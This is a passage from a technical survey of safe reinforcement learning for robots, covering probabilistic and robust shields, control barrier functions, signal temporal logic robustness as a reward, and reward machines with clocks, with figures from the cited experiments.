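Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible in the situations that didn't arise. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations, which keeps the risk within the limit but blocks far more. Saturated shields fall between the two. They keep the risk within the limit and can't permit any further policy without exceeding it. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield permits reckless driving on the left and blocks it on the right.

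A program can bring a shield closer to saturation by going through records of past runs and permitting one recorded choice at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It can also do this between runs while the agent is in use, but not safely during a run, because what the shield permits would then depend on random outcomes already observed in that run.

In one test, a simulated delivery drone had a 24 per cent chance of crashing without a shield, above the 20 per cent limit. A classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, removed the risk but permitted only 21 per cent of the drone's choices. A variant of the δ-shield permitted all of them and left the risk at 24 per cent. The shield built from records permitted 66 per cent with a risk of 20 per cent, and the one built between runs permitted 54 per cent with a risk of 16 per cent. These shields had no advantage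 over the classical one when the drone chose its actions at random, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a recorded run.

### Probabilities estimated from data

So far the probabilities in the model have been exact, but in practice they are estimated from data. If a person stepped into an aisle on 10 out of 100 occasions, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. With 100 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 8.2–12.0 per cent.

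Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each action instead of a single probability for each next state. The run starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted risk. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The shield permits the action and budgets if the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no more than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state.

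In the coin-toss example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right, which lets it drive recklessly only on the left, or do the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. The method doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent has to commit to an assignment before the coin lands, and this gives the shield information about the corridor the agent never enters. If the coin's chance of landing on the left is known only to be between 40 and 60 per cent, an agent that assigns 0 to the right can assign at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, to the left. It can then drive recklessly there with that probability.

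Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy that obeys it keeps the risk within the limit for all the transition probabilities in the model. They also prove that the agent always has a permitted way to continue. Soundness requires an upper bound on the achievable risk in each state, and the bound for the starting state must not exceed the limit.

The paper's other main theorem, on optimality, guarantees that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns nearly as much reward. The gap vanishes if the risk bounds are exact. The theorem requires the total reward to be bounded and the starting risk bound to be strictly below the limit. Each sequence of simplified states must also correspond to only one possible sequence of real states, so that the simplified model loses no relevant history. According to the paper's summary, the shield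 admits every safe policy, but the theorem guarantees only that it admits a policy with a similar reward.

When the sets are estimated from data, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the claim that they contain the true probabilities, which was 95 per cent in the experiments. Data alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the user must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that do. In tests on small games and a media-streaming task, the robust shields met their safety targets, while shields built from simple averages often missed them when data were scarce. With very little data, the sets could be too wide for any shield to meet the target. Each safety estimate came from only 15 test runs, so the proofs are better evidence for the method than the tests.

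### When the robot doesn't know the full state

A robot often can't tell which state it is in. It may know only that a person is in one of three aisles. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, handle this by tracking the set of all states consistent with the robot's actions and observations. The shield permits an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, the new set is one from which it can still stay safe. If an action is dangerous only when the person is in the second aisle, the shield blocks it until the robot has ruled out that aisle. In one test environment, the agent could scan the area to shrink the set before moving.

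To build this shield, the engineer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model can include transitions that never happen, though these may make the shield stricter than necessary. A transition missing from the model can make the shield unsafe.

### After the shield comes off

An agent trained under a shield has never experienced the accidents that the shield prevented. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the consequences in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first or to make the other snake crash into it. While the snake moves along a corridor, their shield uses a model checker to calculate the risk of each turn at the next crossing.

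Könighofer and colleagues trained four versions of an agent for 270,000 steps each, with rewards that encouraged it to cut off the other snake. One version had no shield. Another had a shield that blocked any turn with a collision risk above 1 per cent. The other two had what they call informed shields, with limits of 1 and 50 per cent, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked turn. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 games with the 1 per cent shield.

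| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

Adding a shield during testing gave 43 more wins to the agent trained without one and 208 more to the agent trained with the ordinary shield. Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because an agent can also lose by eating too slowly. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also counted collisions directly, pausing training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield. Agents trained with shields collided more often in these games. So did a more cautious agent that concentrated on apples, although the strict informed shield considerably reduced that agent's collisions. All the shielded versions earned more reward during training, so someone who looked only at the training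 scores would have expected the opposite.

The agent with the ordinary shield did worse than the unshielded one because a blocked turn never leads to a bad reward, so the agent does not learn that the turn is worse than others. The informed shields do penalise blocked turns, but the agents with these shields also did worse. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. It applies to a turn that could lead to a crash several moves later, and such a penalty may be harder to learn from than the crash itself.

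Carr and colleagues got a different result when they trained agents on six tasks for 5,000 episodes and, in some versions, removed the shield after the first 1,000. The table shows the average number of episodes with a violation.

| Training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

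Here, agents that began with a shield ended up safer than those that never had one, most likely because they kept learning after the shield was removed, whereas the Snake agents had to play with the policy they had learned under it. The tasks were also hard to complete by chance, so the shield helped the agents find the reward at all. In gradual removal, the shield is applied with a falling probability, so the agent meets a few penalties while the shield still prevents most accidents. This partly explains why there were so few violations during training, but not why there were so few afterwards.

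### Safe but stuck

A shield that enforces "always keep half a metre from people" allows a robot to never move. Carr and colleagues therefore also block actions that lead to states from which the goal can't be reached. They prove that an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will then eventually reach the goal, but they don't bound how long this takes. In one of their tasks, an agent choosing actions at random reached the goal in about 1 per cent of runs without a shield and in only 8 per cent with one.

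Strict limits can also get in the way of the task. The cautious Snake agent earned slightly less in training with a 1 per cent limit than with a 50 per cent limit, because the strict shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk. This gave the other snake time to finish first. Jansen and colleagues propose lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. This gets a stuck robot moving, but it means accepting more risk when the safe options have run out.

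Some shields enforce progress as part of the specification. They typically need an assumption about the surroundings, as in "if people always eventually leave the aisle, the robot always eventually reaches the dock." If someone leaves a trolley in the aisle for good, the assumption is false, the whole formula holds automatically, and the shield no longer has to get the robot to the dock. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes repairing the specification when an assumption fails. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for rules that guarantee something about the system if assumptions about its surroundings hold, and it makes synthesis comparatively fast. The method detects broken assumptions, uses a logic-based learning program to find new ones consistent with what has happened, and builds a new shield from them. It weakens the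 robot's goals only if they have become impossible. The method can react only to assumptions that fail at a definite moment, such as "nobody blocks the aisle for more than a minute", and not to a pure liveness assumption such as "the trolley will eventually move".

### Control barrier functions

The shields above choose from a finite list of actions in a finite model. For continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the system is safe, much like an STL predicate. The controller may choose any action that keeps

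rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h can fall while the system is well inside the safe region, but it has to fall more and more slowly near the edge, and at the edge it can't fall at all. A system that starts with h at or above zero therefore stays there.

For a robot that can change its speed instantly and a person standing still, h can be d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres away. If the policy selects a higher speed, a small optimisation program finds the permitted action closest to the one selected. The method is therefore a kind of post-posed shield that adjusts an action instead of replacing it outright.

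A real robot needs time to brake, so d − 0.5 is not a valid barrier. When the robot is half a metre from the person and at full speed, no available action would stop h from falling. With the same brakes as in the Simplex example, the robot's stopping distance is v² metres at a speed of v metres per second. For a stationary person, h = d − 0.5 − v² therefore works, and it reaches zero exactly where the robot has to start braking.

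Finding a valid h is the continuous counterpart of computing the winning region, and for a complicated robot among moving people it can be just as hard. Once the engineer has found one, the check at each step is fast enough to run during training. Cheng and colleagues (2019), cited by Jansen and colleagues, used barrier functions this way to limit a learning agent's exploration. A barrier can also change with time to enforce a deadline. For example, h = 0.3 + (10 − t) − s, where s is the distance to the shelf in metres and t the time in seconds, requires the robot to be within 10.3 metres of the shelf at the start and within 0.3 metres after ten seconds. The robot can satisfy this barrier only if it can approach at one metre per second whenever it is at the maximum allowed distance. If a person is standing in the way, the clearance barrier may forbid that speed, and then no action satisfies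 both barriers.

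## Robustness as a training reward

A shield can keep a robot from hitting people, but teaching the robot to fetch something requires a reward. The robustness score is a candidate because software can compute it directly from the formula, and it is higher for runs that come closer to following the rule. But it scores a whole run, whereas in standard reinforcement learning each step has its own reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

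### One step, two scores

Suppose the only rule is that the robot must come within 0.3 metres of the shelf at some point between time 0 and time 4. In both runs below, the robot is at the same spot at time 3, one metre from the shelf.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, distance to shelf (m) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First run, margin | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Second run, distance to shelf (m) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
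| Second run, margin | −2.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

In the last second of both runs, the robot drives to within 0.1 metres of the shelf. This raises the best margin of the second run from −0.7 to 0.2. The first run already had a margin of 0.2 from its visit at time 1, so its score doesn't change. A reward based only on position, time and action can't be right for both runs, because the same step from the same place at the same time adds 0.9 to one score and nothing to the other.

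Learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, but the score of an "eventually" formula is a maximum over the run, and the score of an "always" formula is a minimum.

### Adding recent history to the state

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) let a designer maximise either the probability of satisfying the specification or the expected robustness, which is the average score of the runs a policy produces. The two objectives can favour different policies. The researchers train with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future return of every action in every state and corrects its estimates after each step.

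Aksaray and colleagues' method applies to formulas of the form "always[0,T] φ" or "eventually[0,T] φ", where the inner formula φ has a short horizon. A short window of positions is enough to tell whether φ holds, so they use the window as the state. If φ has a horizon of two steps, a state consists of the last three positions. When the robot moves, the new position is added and the oldest is dropped. They call this model a τ-MDP, where τ is the number of positions in the window. The score of φ then depends only on the current state.

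They then turn the maximum or minimum over all windows into a sum. They start from log-sum-exp, which contains a sum of one exponential per window, and drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β in front of that sum because neither affects which run scores highest. Each step then earns exp(βρ) for an "eventually" formula and −exp(−βρ) for an "always" formula, where ρ is the score of φ in the current window. To maximise satisfaction probability instead, they replace ρ with 1 when φ holds and 0 when it doesn't.

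Aksaray and colleagues state that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the smoothing error, ln(n)/β for n windows. This is true if every action has a deterministic outcome, but their proof doesn't work for random outcomes, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Suppose one route always gives a margin of 1, while another gives a margin of 2 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. The expected robustness is 1 for the first route and −0.7 for the second. With β = 50, the value they used, the learner compares exp(50) with roughly exp(100)/10 and chooses the second route. The reward for satisfaction probability has a related flaw, because it increases with the number of windows that satisfy φ. For an "eventually" formula, a policy that satisfies φ in five windows half the time gets a higher reward than one that satisfies it in a single window every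 time.

They tested the method on small grids, where the agent could stay put or move to any neighbouring cell, and its moves went as intended 93 per cent of the time. In the first task, the agent had seven steps to reach a corner region of a 36-cell grid, which it could do without keeping track of its past positions. In the second, on a 16-cell grid, it had to visit each of two cells at least once in every three consecutive positions.

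| Task | Trained to maximise | Runs that satisfied the formula | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | satisfaction probability | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| Reach the corner | expected robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
| Keep visiting two cells | satisfaction probability | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| Keep visiting two cells | expected robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

In the first task, the agent trained on robustness went on to the far corner, where the margin is 1.5. The other agent usually stayed just inside the region.

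The drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon. In the second task, the 16 cells became 676 possible windows of three positions. Each extra position multiplies that number by nearly seven, so a horizon of ten steps on the same grid would give about 3.3 billion windows.

### Partial credit

Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap in the second task to partial credit. Robustness gives an agent that almost alternates between the two cells a higher score than one that never goes near them, so the learner can improve on a near miss before it first succeeds.

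*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a more extreme case. A simulated robot had to visit both a green region and a blue region at least once every four time units. After 1,200 training episodes, the policy trained on satisfaction probability never satisfied the formula in testing, while the policy trained on robustness always did. On an easier task, both policies always succeeded.

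No policy can satisfy the formula more often than one that maximises the probability of satisfying it, so the gaps show which signal leads to faster learning when training is limited. Training in the 2016 experiments was more limited than the 2,000 episodes suggest, because the learning rate shrank by 5 per cent per episode. After the first hundred episodes, each correction removed less than 1 per cent of an estimate's error. Both papers report only one trained policy per objective for each task, so another training run might give a different gap.

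Robustness has a second advantage when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so, as Jones and colleagues point out, maximising that probability can return any policy. Maximising robustness returns one that comes as close as possible to satisfying the formula. For example, a robot with a top speed of one metre per second can't reach a shelf six metres away in four seconds, but if it is trained to maximise robustness, it will drive towards the shelf and finish two metres away.

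However, "as close as possible" refers only to the clause with the lowest score, here the shelf clause at −1.7. A collision scores only −0.5, so hitting someone on the way wouldn't change the warehouse rule's score. If deadlines are sometimes impossible, the designer needs a separate penalty or a shield to protect people.

### Scoring the finished episode

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use the robustness of each completed episode as a single reward. Their learning algorithm runs a batch of random variations of a controller, weights each run by the exponential of its reward, and moves the controller towards the runs with the highest weights. Because it compares whole runs, it needs no reward for individual steps, and it can handle continuous positions and speeds. But the controller has no memory. It is a sequence of commands, one for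 each time step, with a fixed rule for correcting deviations. This works when every run goes much the same way, but it would probably work poorly in a warehouse where people can interrupt the robot halfway.

They write their rules in truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), which they designed for runs of any finite length. Its basic statements are numerical inequalities, as in STL, but its operators don't need time limits, while every operator needs one in the version of STL they compare it with. With that version, a designer teaching a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to set a deadline for each stage, such as opening the door, and a deadline too short for the hardware would make the task impossible. TLTL also has a "then" operator, where "φ then ψ" means that ψ is true at some point and φ was true at some point before it.

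Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. One task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. The other was to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave fixed amounts, such as 5 for reaching the goal and −2 for entering an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with the best weights they could find by search.

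On the single-goal task, the weighted distances did about as well as robustness. On the three-goal task, robustness did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed amounts. Success was measured by TLTL robustness, which favours the learner trained on it. The share of runs that satisfied the formula would have been a fairer measure.

They also trained a real Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to touch the table or the toaster, to reach the slot at some point, and to keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of ten runs, about 80 minutes of movement in total. During training they removed the toaster and penalised the arm for entering the space the toaster would occupy. The trained policy succeeded in all ten trials. A policy trained with a hand-written reward failed because it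 never learned when to open the gripper.

That reward had three weights, and a thorough search for good values wasn't feasible on a physical robot. The experiment therefore shows that the formula needed less tuning, but not that every hand-written reward would fail. The formula still needed some tuning, because the gripper reading runs from 0 to 100 and Li and colleagues rescaled its margins by hand to match the others. They regard taking the minimum over clauses as a strength, because it makes the learner concentrate on the clause with the lowest robustness. Varnai and Dimarogonas later criticised the same property, which they called shadowing.

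### Rewards on partial trajectories

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object to both methods. The number of states in a τ-MDP grows exponentially with the horizon, and a single score at the end gives every step in the episode the same credit. Their own method calculates a reward for each step while the episode is still running. It applies to formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ" with no time limit on the outer operator, and it has three steps:

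1. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps and store that slice of the trajectory.
2. For each state in the slice, compute the robustness of φ from that state to the end of the slice, ignoring everything outside it.
3. Use these numbers as the rewards for the states, and let the learning algorithm update the policy.

Suppose φ requires the warehouse robot to be at least half a metre from people now and to reach the shelf eventually. In the original five-second run, the slice from time 0 to time 2 has a best shelf margin of −0.7, so all three states get a reward of −0.7. In the slice from time 2 to time 4, the robot reaches the shelf and all three states get 0.2. The learner now receives a higher reward for the second part of the run, which went better than the first.

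But the state at time 2 gets a reward of −0.7 at the end of one slice and 0.2 at the start of the other. The reward depends on what the robot does in the rest of the slice, so the present state and action still don't determine it. The learner also sums the rewards, whereas "always" takes their minimum, so many steps with a comfortable margin can make up for a violation.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's first test was the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track. An agent can earn this reward while letting the cart drift slowly until the episode ends. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh instead required the pole to stay within 2 degrees of upright, the cart to stay near the centre, and the cart's speed to eventually fall almost to zero. Agents trained this way balanced the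 pole for longer and learned to do so earlier in training. The published curves show how long the pole stayed up, but not whether the cart stopped drifting.

In the second test, a simulated drone had five seconds to get within 5 centimetres of a target without rotating too fast. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report that it learned faster and earned a higher normalised reward than a drone trained with a hand-tuned reward. But they measured each drone by its own reward, so the comparison doesn't show which one flew better. Each slice lasted only half a second (100 steps of 5 milliseconds), so the reward could cover only a tenth of the five seconds the formula allowed.

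In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) instead reward each step with the change in the robustness of the run so far. Their specifications are trees that combine STL formulas. For the original warehouse run, the successive robustness values are −2.7, −1.7, −0.7, −0.1 and 0.2, so the four moves receive rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final robustness minus the starting robustness, so they rank complete runs from the same starting point exactly as robustness does.

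This signal can disappear. If a person comes within 0.4 metres of the robot, the "always" clause stays at −0.1 or below for the rest of the run, and the robot receives no reward for backing away. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty for every step spent in violation, and another term that rewards progress on clauses whose values are hidden by a lower one. The rewards still depend on the run's history. In the two runs that reached the same point one metre from the shelf, the last step would earn 0.9 in one and nothing in the other.

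### As baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the early methods mostly as baselines for newer ones. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) tested several of them on ten STL tasks in each of five simulated environments. In the simplest, a point moving in a plane, the τ-MDP satisfied the formula in 84.1 per cent of tests, against 87.5 per cent for their own method, which divides a formula into subgoals with set times. The τ-MDP's success rate there dropped sharply on longer tasks, and it did far worse in the other four environments. With a drone and a four-legged robot, most of the baselines stayed below 10 per cent, while the new method reached 86.5 and 61.6 per cent. The baselines had ten attempts from each starting position, of which only the best counted, while the new method had one.

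Meng and colleagues also trained their own agent with robustness as its only reward. It succeeded in only 11.7 per cent of tests, compared with 89.0 per cent with the full reward. Most of the improvement came from penalising broken constraints and rewarding the agent for getting closer to its current subgoal. The agent's state included the time and its progress through the subgoals, but this memory was not enough because a robustness score for a whole run gave the agent too little guidance.

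*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) lists the method of Aksaray and colleagues among those that cover only part of STL and must store past states, but doesn't test it. In the paper's alternative, a separate program first computes a moving region, and any robot that stays inside this region satisfies the formula. The reward is highest at the centre of the region, so the agent needs to know only its state and the time.

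In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) rewarded agents with robustness at every step. Each agent had either the last 5, 50 or 500 readings or a recurrent network that learns what to remember. One rule required the agent to visit a region on one side, then a region on the other, without leaving a safe area. These agents were competitive on this rule in only one of five simulated environments. Their performance fell substantially when a second rule also required them to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the agent with 500 readings had a record of the whole episode, but it still couldn't reliably learn to meet the deadline. Agents with a compact memory derived from the formula satisfied the second rule nearly every time.

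## Reward machines, clocks and subgoals as memory

In Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, an automaton runs beside the agent, as in the product MDP, and serves as its compact memory. The agent chooses each action based on the world state and the automaton state, and needs no other record of the past.

### Two trips to the dock

Suppose the warehouse robot must fetch the parcel, deliver it to the dock and never enter the aisle. This task is stricter than the earlier errand, which allowed the robot to enter the aisle before fetching the parcel. If the run ends on delivery, the automaton needs four states: *empty*, *carrying*, *done* and *failed*. The table shows which state each label leads to.

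| State | *shelf* | *dock* | *aisle* | *corridor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *empty* | *carrying* | *empty* | *failed* | *empty* |
| *carrying* | *carrying* | *done*, reward 1 | *failed* | *carrying* |

Every other move earns 0, and the run ends at *done* or *failed*. With four places and two automaton states in which the run continues, the product MDP has eight non-terminal pairs. The probabilities come entirely from the robot's movements, because the label of the new place determines the automaton's next state.

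In the following episode, the robot begins by driving to the dock with nothing to deliver.

| Step | Place | Automaton | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | corridor | *empty* | |
| 1 | dock | *empty* | 0 |
| 2 | corridor | *empty* | 0 |
| 3 | shelf | *carrying* | 0 |
| 4 | corridor | *carrying* | 0 |
| 5 | dock | *done* | 1 |

The robot drives from the corridor to the dock twice and earns 0 the first time and 1 the second. A learner that observes only the place can't predict this reward, but one that observes the pair can. It can also learn to head for the shelf from "corridor, *empty*" and for the dock from "corridor, *carrying*".

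Every successful run earns 1 in total and every other run earns 0, so without discounting the average return equals the satisfaction probability. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) proves this for runs of limited length. Discounting also rewards speed, so it can change which policy scores highest.

### Reward machines

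An automaton that pays rewards in this way is a reward machine. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by three components:

- a finite set of states, with one starting state and possibly some terminal ones;
- a transition function, which gives the next state from the present state and the basic statements that are now true;
- a reward function for each state, which can depend on the agent's position and action. In the simple version, as in the warehouse, the machine pays a fixed number for each state and label.

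A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. More states let it express sequences, loops and conditions, but a finite machine can't count without limit. For example, it can't reward the robot for visiting the dock exactly as often as the shelf. The machine also depends on the labelling function, so a false *dock* reading produces a false reward.

Because the learner knows the machine's rules, it can learn about several machine states from one movement. At step 1 above, the robot reached the dock empty-handed and earned 0. The learner can calculate that the same movement would have earned 1 in the *carrying* state, and it learns from both versions. By the time the robot first picks up a parcel, it may already have learned the way to the dock. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the calculated versions counterfactual experiences and prove that Q-learning with them still converges to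 an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method assumes that the robot moves the same way in both machine states. This would be wrong if a loaded robot braked more slowly and the state of the world didn't include the load.

They also propose training a separate skill for each transition of the reward machine, with a higher-level policy to choose among the skills. This method can learn quickly but may settle on a worse route. In their example of fetching coffee for an office, the coffee skill goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

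A reward given only at the end can still be too rare to learn from. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimate the distance remaining through the automaton's later stages and reward each step that shortens it. They prove that this addition doesn't change which policies are best. On a grid of 36 cells with a 15-step deadline, their agent reached a 100 per cent satisfaction rate sooner than agents trained with the end reward alone or with Aksaray and colleagues' windows of past positions.

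Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write their reward machines by hand and use short STL formulas to trigger the transitions. In one task, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents settled near A and collected 2 per step. The researchers then added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed left of centre for 300 steps, and agents learned the whole task in all ten training runs.

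### Why deadlines need clocks

*On MITL and alternating timed automata* (Brihaye, Estiévenart and Geeraerts, 2013) points out that finite automata and LTL describe the order of events but not the time between them. For example, an ordinary automaton reads "corridor, corridor, shelf" the same way whether the trip took three seconds or three minutes.

If every step takes the same time, an automaton can track time by counting steps. Balakrishnan and colleagues represent a deadline as a chain with one state per step, so a ten-second deadline at 100 readings per second needs about 1,000 states. If the time between readings can be any real number, no finite chain can represent the deadline exactly.

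Timed automata solve this with clocks that run continuously and that transitions can test or reset. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines and lets the agent wait before acting. The state then includes the clock values. If time comes in whole units and the largest number in the rule is 10, each clock needs only 12 values, from 0 to 10 and "more than 10", so two clocks have 144 combinations.

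With real-valued time, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent has to wait for more than zero time and loses reward for every moment it waits. Its return approaches 11.3 as the wait gets shorter, but never reaches it. An agent restricted to whole units of time can't do better than about −3.7.

In Roy and colleagues' method, the designer writes the machine and chooses the number of clocks. Deriving the machine from a formula is harder, because a formula may start a new deadline at every event. For example, if each request must lead to a shelf visit between two and three seconds later, requests at 0, 0.3 and 0.7 seconds each have their own window, and any number of requests can arrive within a second.

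An alternating timed automaton handles this by making copies of itself. Each request starts a copy with a clock at zero, and the automaton accepts the run only if every copy does. Its description grows only in proportion to the formula, but the number of copies has no limit. Brihaye and colleagues limit it by storing intervals of clock values instead of single values. One shelf visit can answer all requests made within a second of each other, so the earliest and latest clocks can represent the whole group. This works for metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which forbids deadlines at a single instant. *On MITL and alternating timed automata over infinite words* (2014) extends the bound to infinite traces and notes that it fails once such deadlines are allowed, because a visit can then answer only the requests made at one earlier instant.

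### The STL reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues build a reward machine from an STL formula by first translating the formula into an alternating automaton. The formula applies to the separate readings the agent receives, which may be unevenly spaced in time. At an "and", the automaton makes copies that must all succeed, and each copy has one clock. At an "or", the agent picks a branch as part of its action.

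The agent's memory is a list in which each entry has a clock value and a set of weights showing how much of that copy of the automaton is in each location. The weights over the whole list add up to one. When the automaton branches at an "and", the branches share the weight equally, and a branch that resets its clock becomes a new entry.

The machine accounts for robustness by giving each predicate a probability of being true, rather than a value of true or false, as if the reading contained random noise. This probability is near one half at the threshold and rises with the margin.

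In their worked example, an agent on a line must eventually reach the zone from 3 to 5, and after that return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The probability of being inside rises from 0.5 at the edge to 1 at half a unit further in. The agent has already committed to staying, so all the weight starts in an accepting location, here called "settled". The full reward per step is 0.1.

| Position | Time since last reading | Probability inside | Original entry | Later entries | Reward |
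|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 settled | 0.2 timing (clock 0) | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 settled | 0.1 timing, 0.1 returned (clock 0.9); 0.2 timing (clock 0) | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 settled | 0.1 late, 0.1 returned (clock 1.2); 0.2 returned (clock 0.3) | 0.09 |

At position 3.1, the machine treats 0.4 of the weight as having left the zone. Half of that stays settled, to detect later departures, and the other half starts a timer. At 5.0, half of the timed weight counts as returned. By the third reading the timer has passed one unit, so the remaining 0.1 is late and earns no further reward. The agent has kept the rule, because all three positions are inside the zone or on its edge, but the machine has penalised it for staying close to the edge. This encourages the agent to keep a margin.

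The reward at each step is r times the weight in accepting locations, and the discount factor in those locations is 1 − r. A run with all its weight there at every step therefore has a return of r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + ⋯ = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1, because a return of 1 requires every copy to be in an accepting location at every step.

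This condition is rarely met, because an unfinished "eventually" earns no reward. An agent that needs any time to reach its goal therefore has a return below 1, even if it always succeeds. The paper describes returns below 1 as lower bounds on the satisfaction probability, but this bound can fail when the weight is shared among copies. Suppose an agent must go back to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a target. If a single reading in the target starts one timer and the agent gets back late, half of the weight is lost and the other half keeps earning reward. An agent that did this in every run would have a return of at least one half and a satisfaction probability of zero.

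Bozkurt and colleagues ran the tests in which agents trained on robustness struggled to return to the centre within 30 steps. The tests used a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand, and also included an easier rule with no deadline. The researchers trained each agent for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds, and tested it on 100 episodes at a time.

They report satisfaction rates as curves, using a filter that keeps local peaks and so hides temporary drops. According to the text, agents with the STL reward machine quickly reached 100 per cent on the easier rule and were at or near the best possible rate on the harder one. They also write that results in one of the arm environments improved when the deadline was added, so the agents can't have satisfied the easier rule perfectly in every environment. A version of the machine with true-or-false predicates satisfied the rules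 about as often but with smaller margins, so the probabilities mainly improved robustness.

The agents that relied on past readings didn't learn from the machine's reward, so the comparison shows that the full method works better, but not how much of the gain comes from the memory.

The list had room for 50 entries, and the machine discards any beyond that, along with their weight. Every reading in a target can start a timer. For a rule of the form "return within 30 steps", only the oldest unanswered timer matters, because a return that meets its deadline also meets the later ones. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest that future versions store intervals, which would remove much of this duplication.

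### Three alternatives

Other recent methods replace the list with a timetable, a moving region or a set of running totals. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses running totals. None of the four methods in the table needs equations for how the robot moves, but they differ in the formulas they cover and in their other assumptions.

| Method | Memory | Formulas covered | Assumptions |
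|---|---|---|---|
| STL reward machine | list of clocks and weights | all of STL on separate readings, while the list has room | the agent can measure every predicate |
| TGPO | timetable, current time and progress flags | STL without "or" or "always eventually" | the agent can measure every predicate; predictable motion |
| Tube reward | current time | all of STL over a fixed period, according to its authors | fully measured state, predictable motion, a region computed beforehand |
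| Quantitative reward monitor | automaton state and running totals | LTL on finite traces, with no time intervals | a labelling function with values from 0 to 1 |

### A timetable of subgoals

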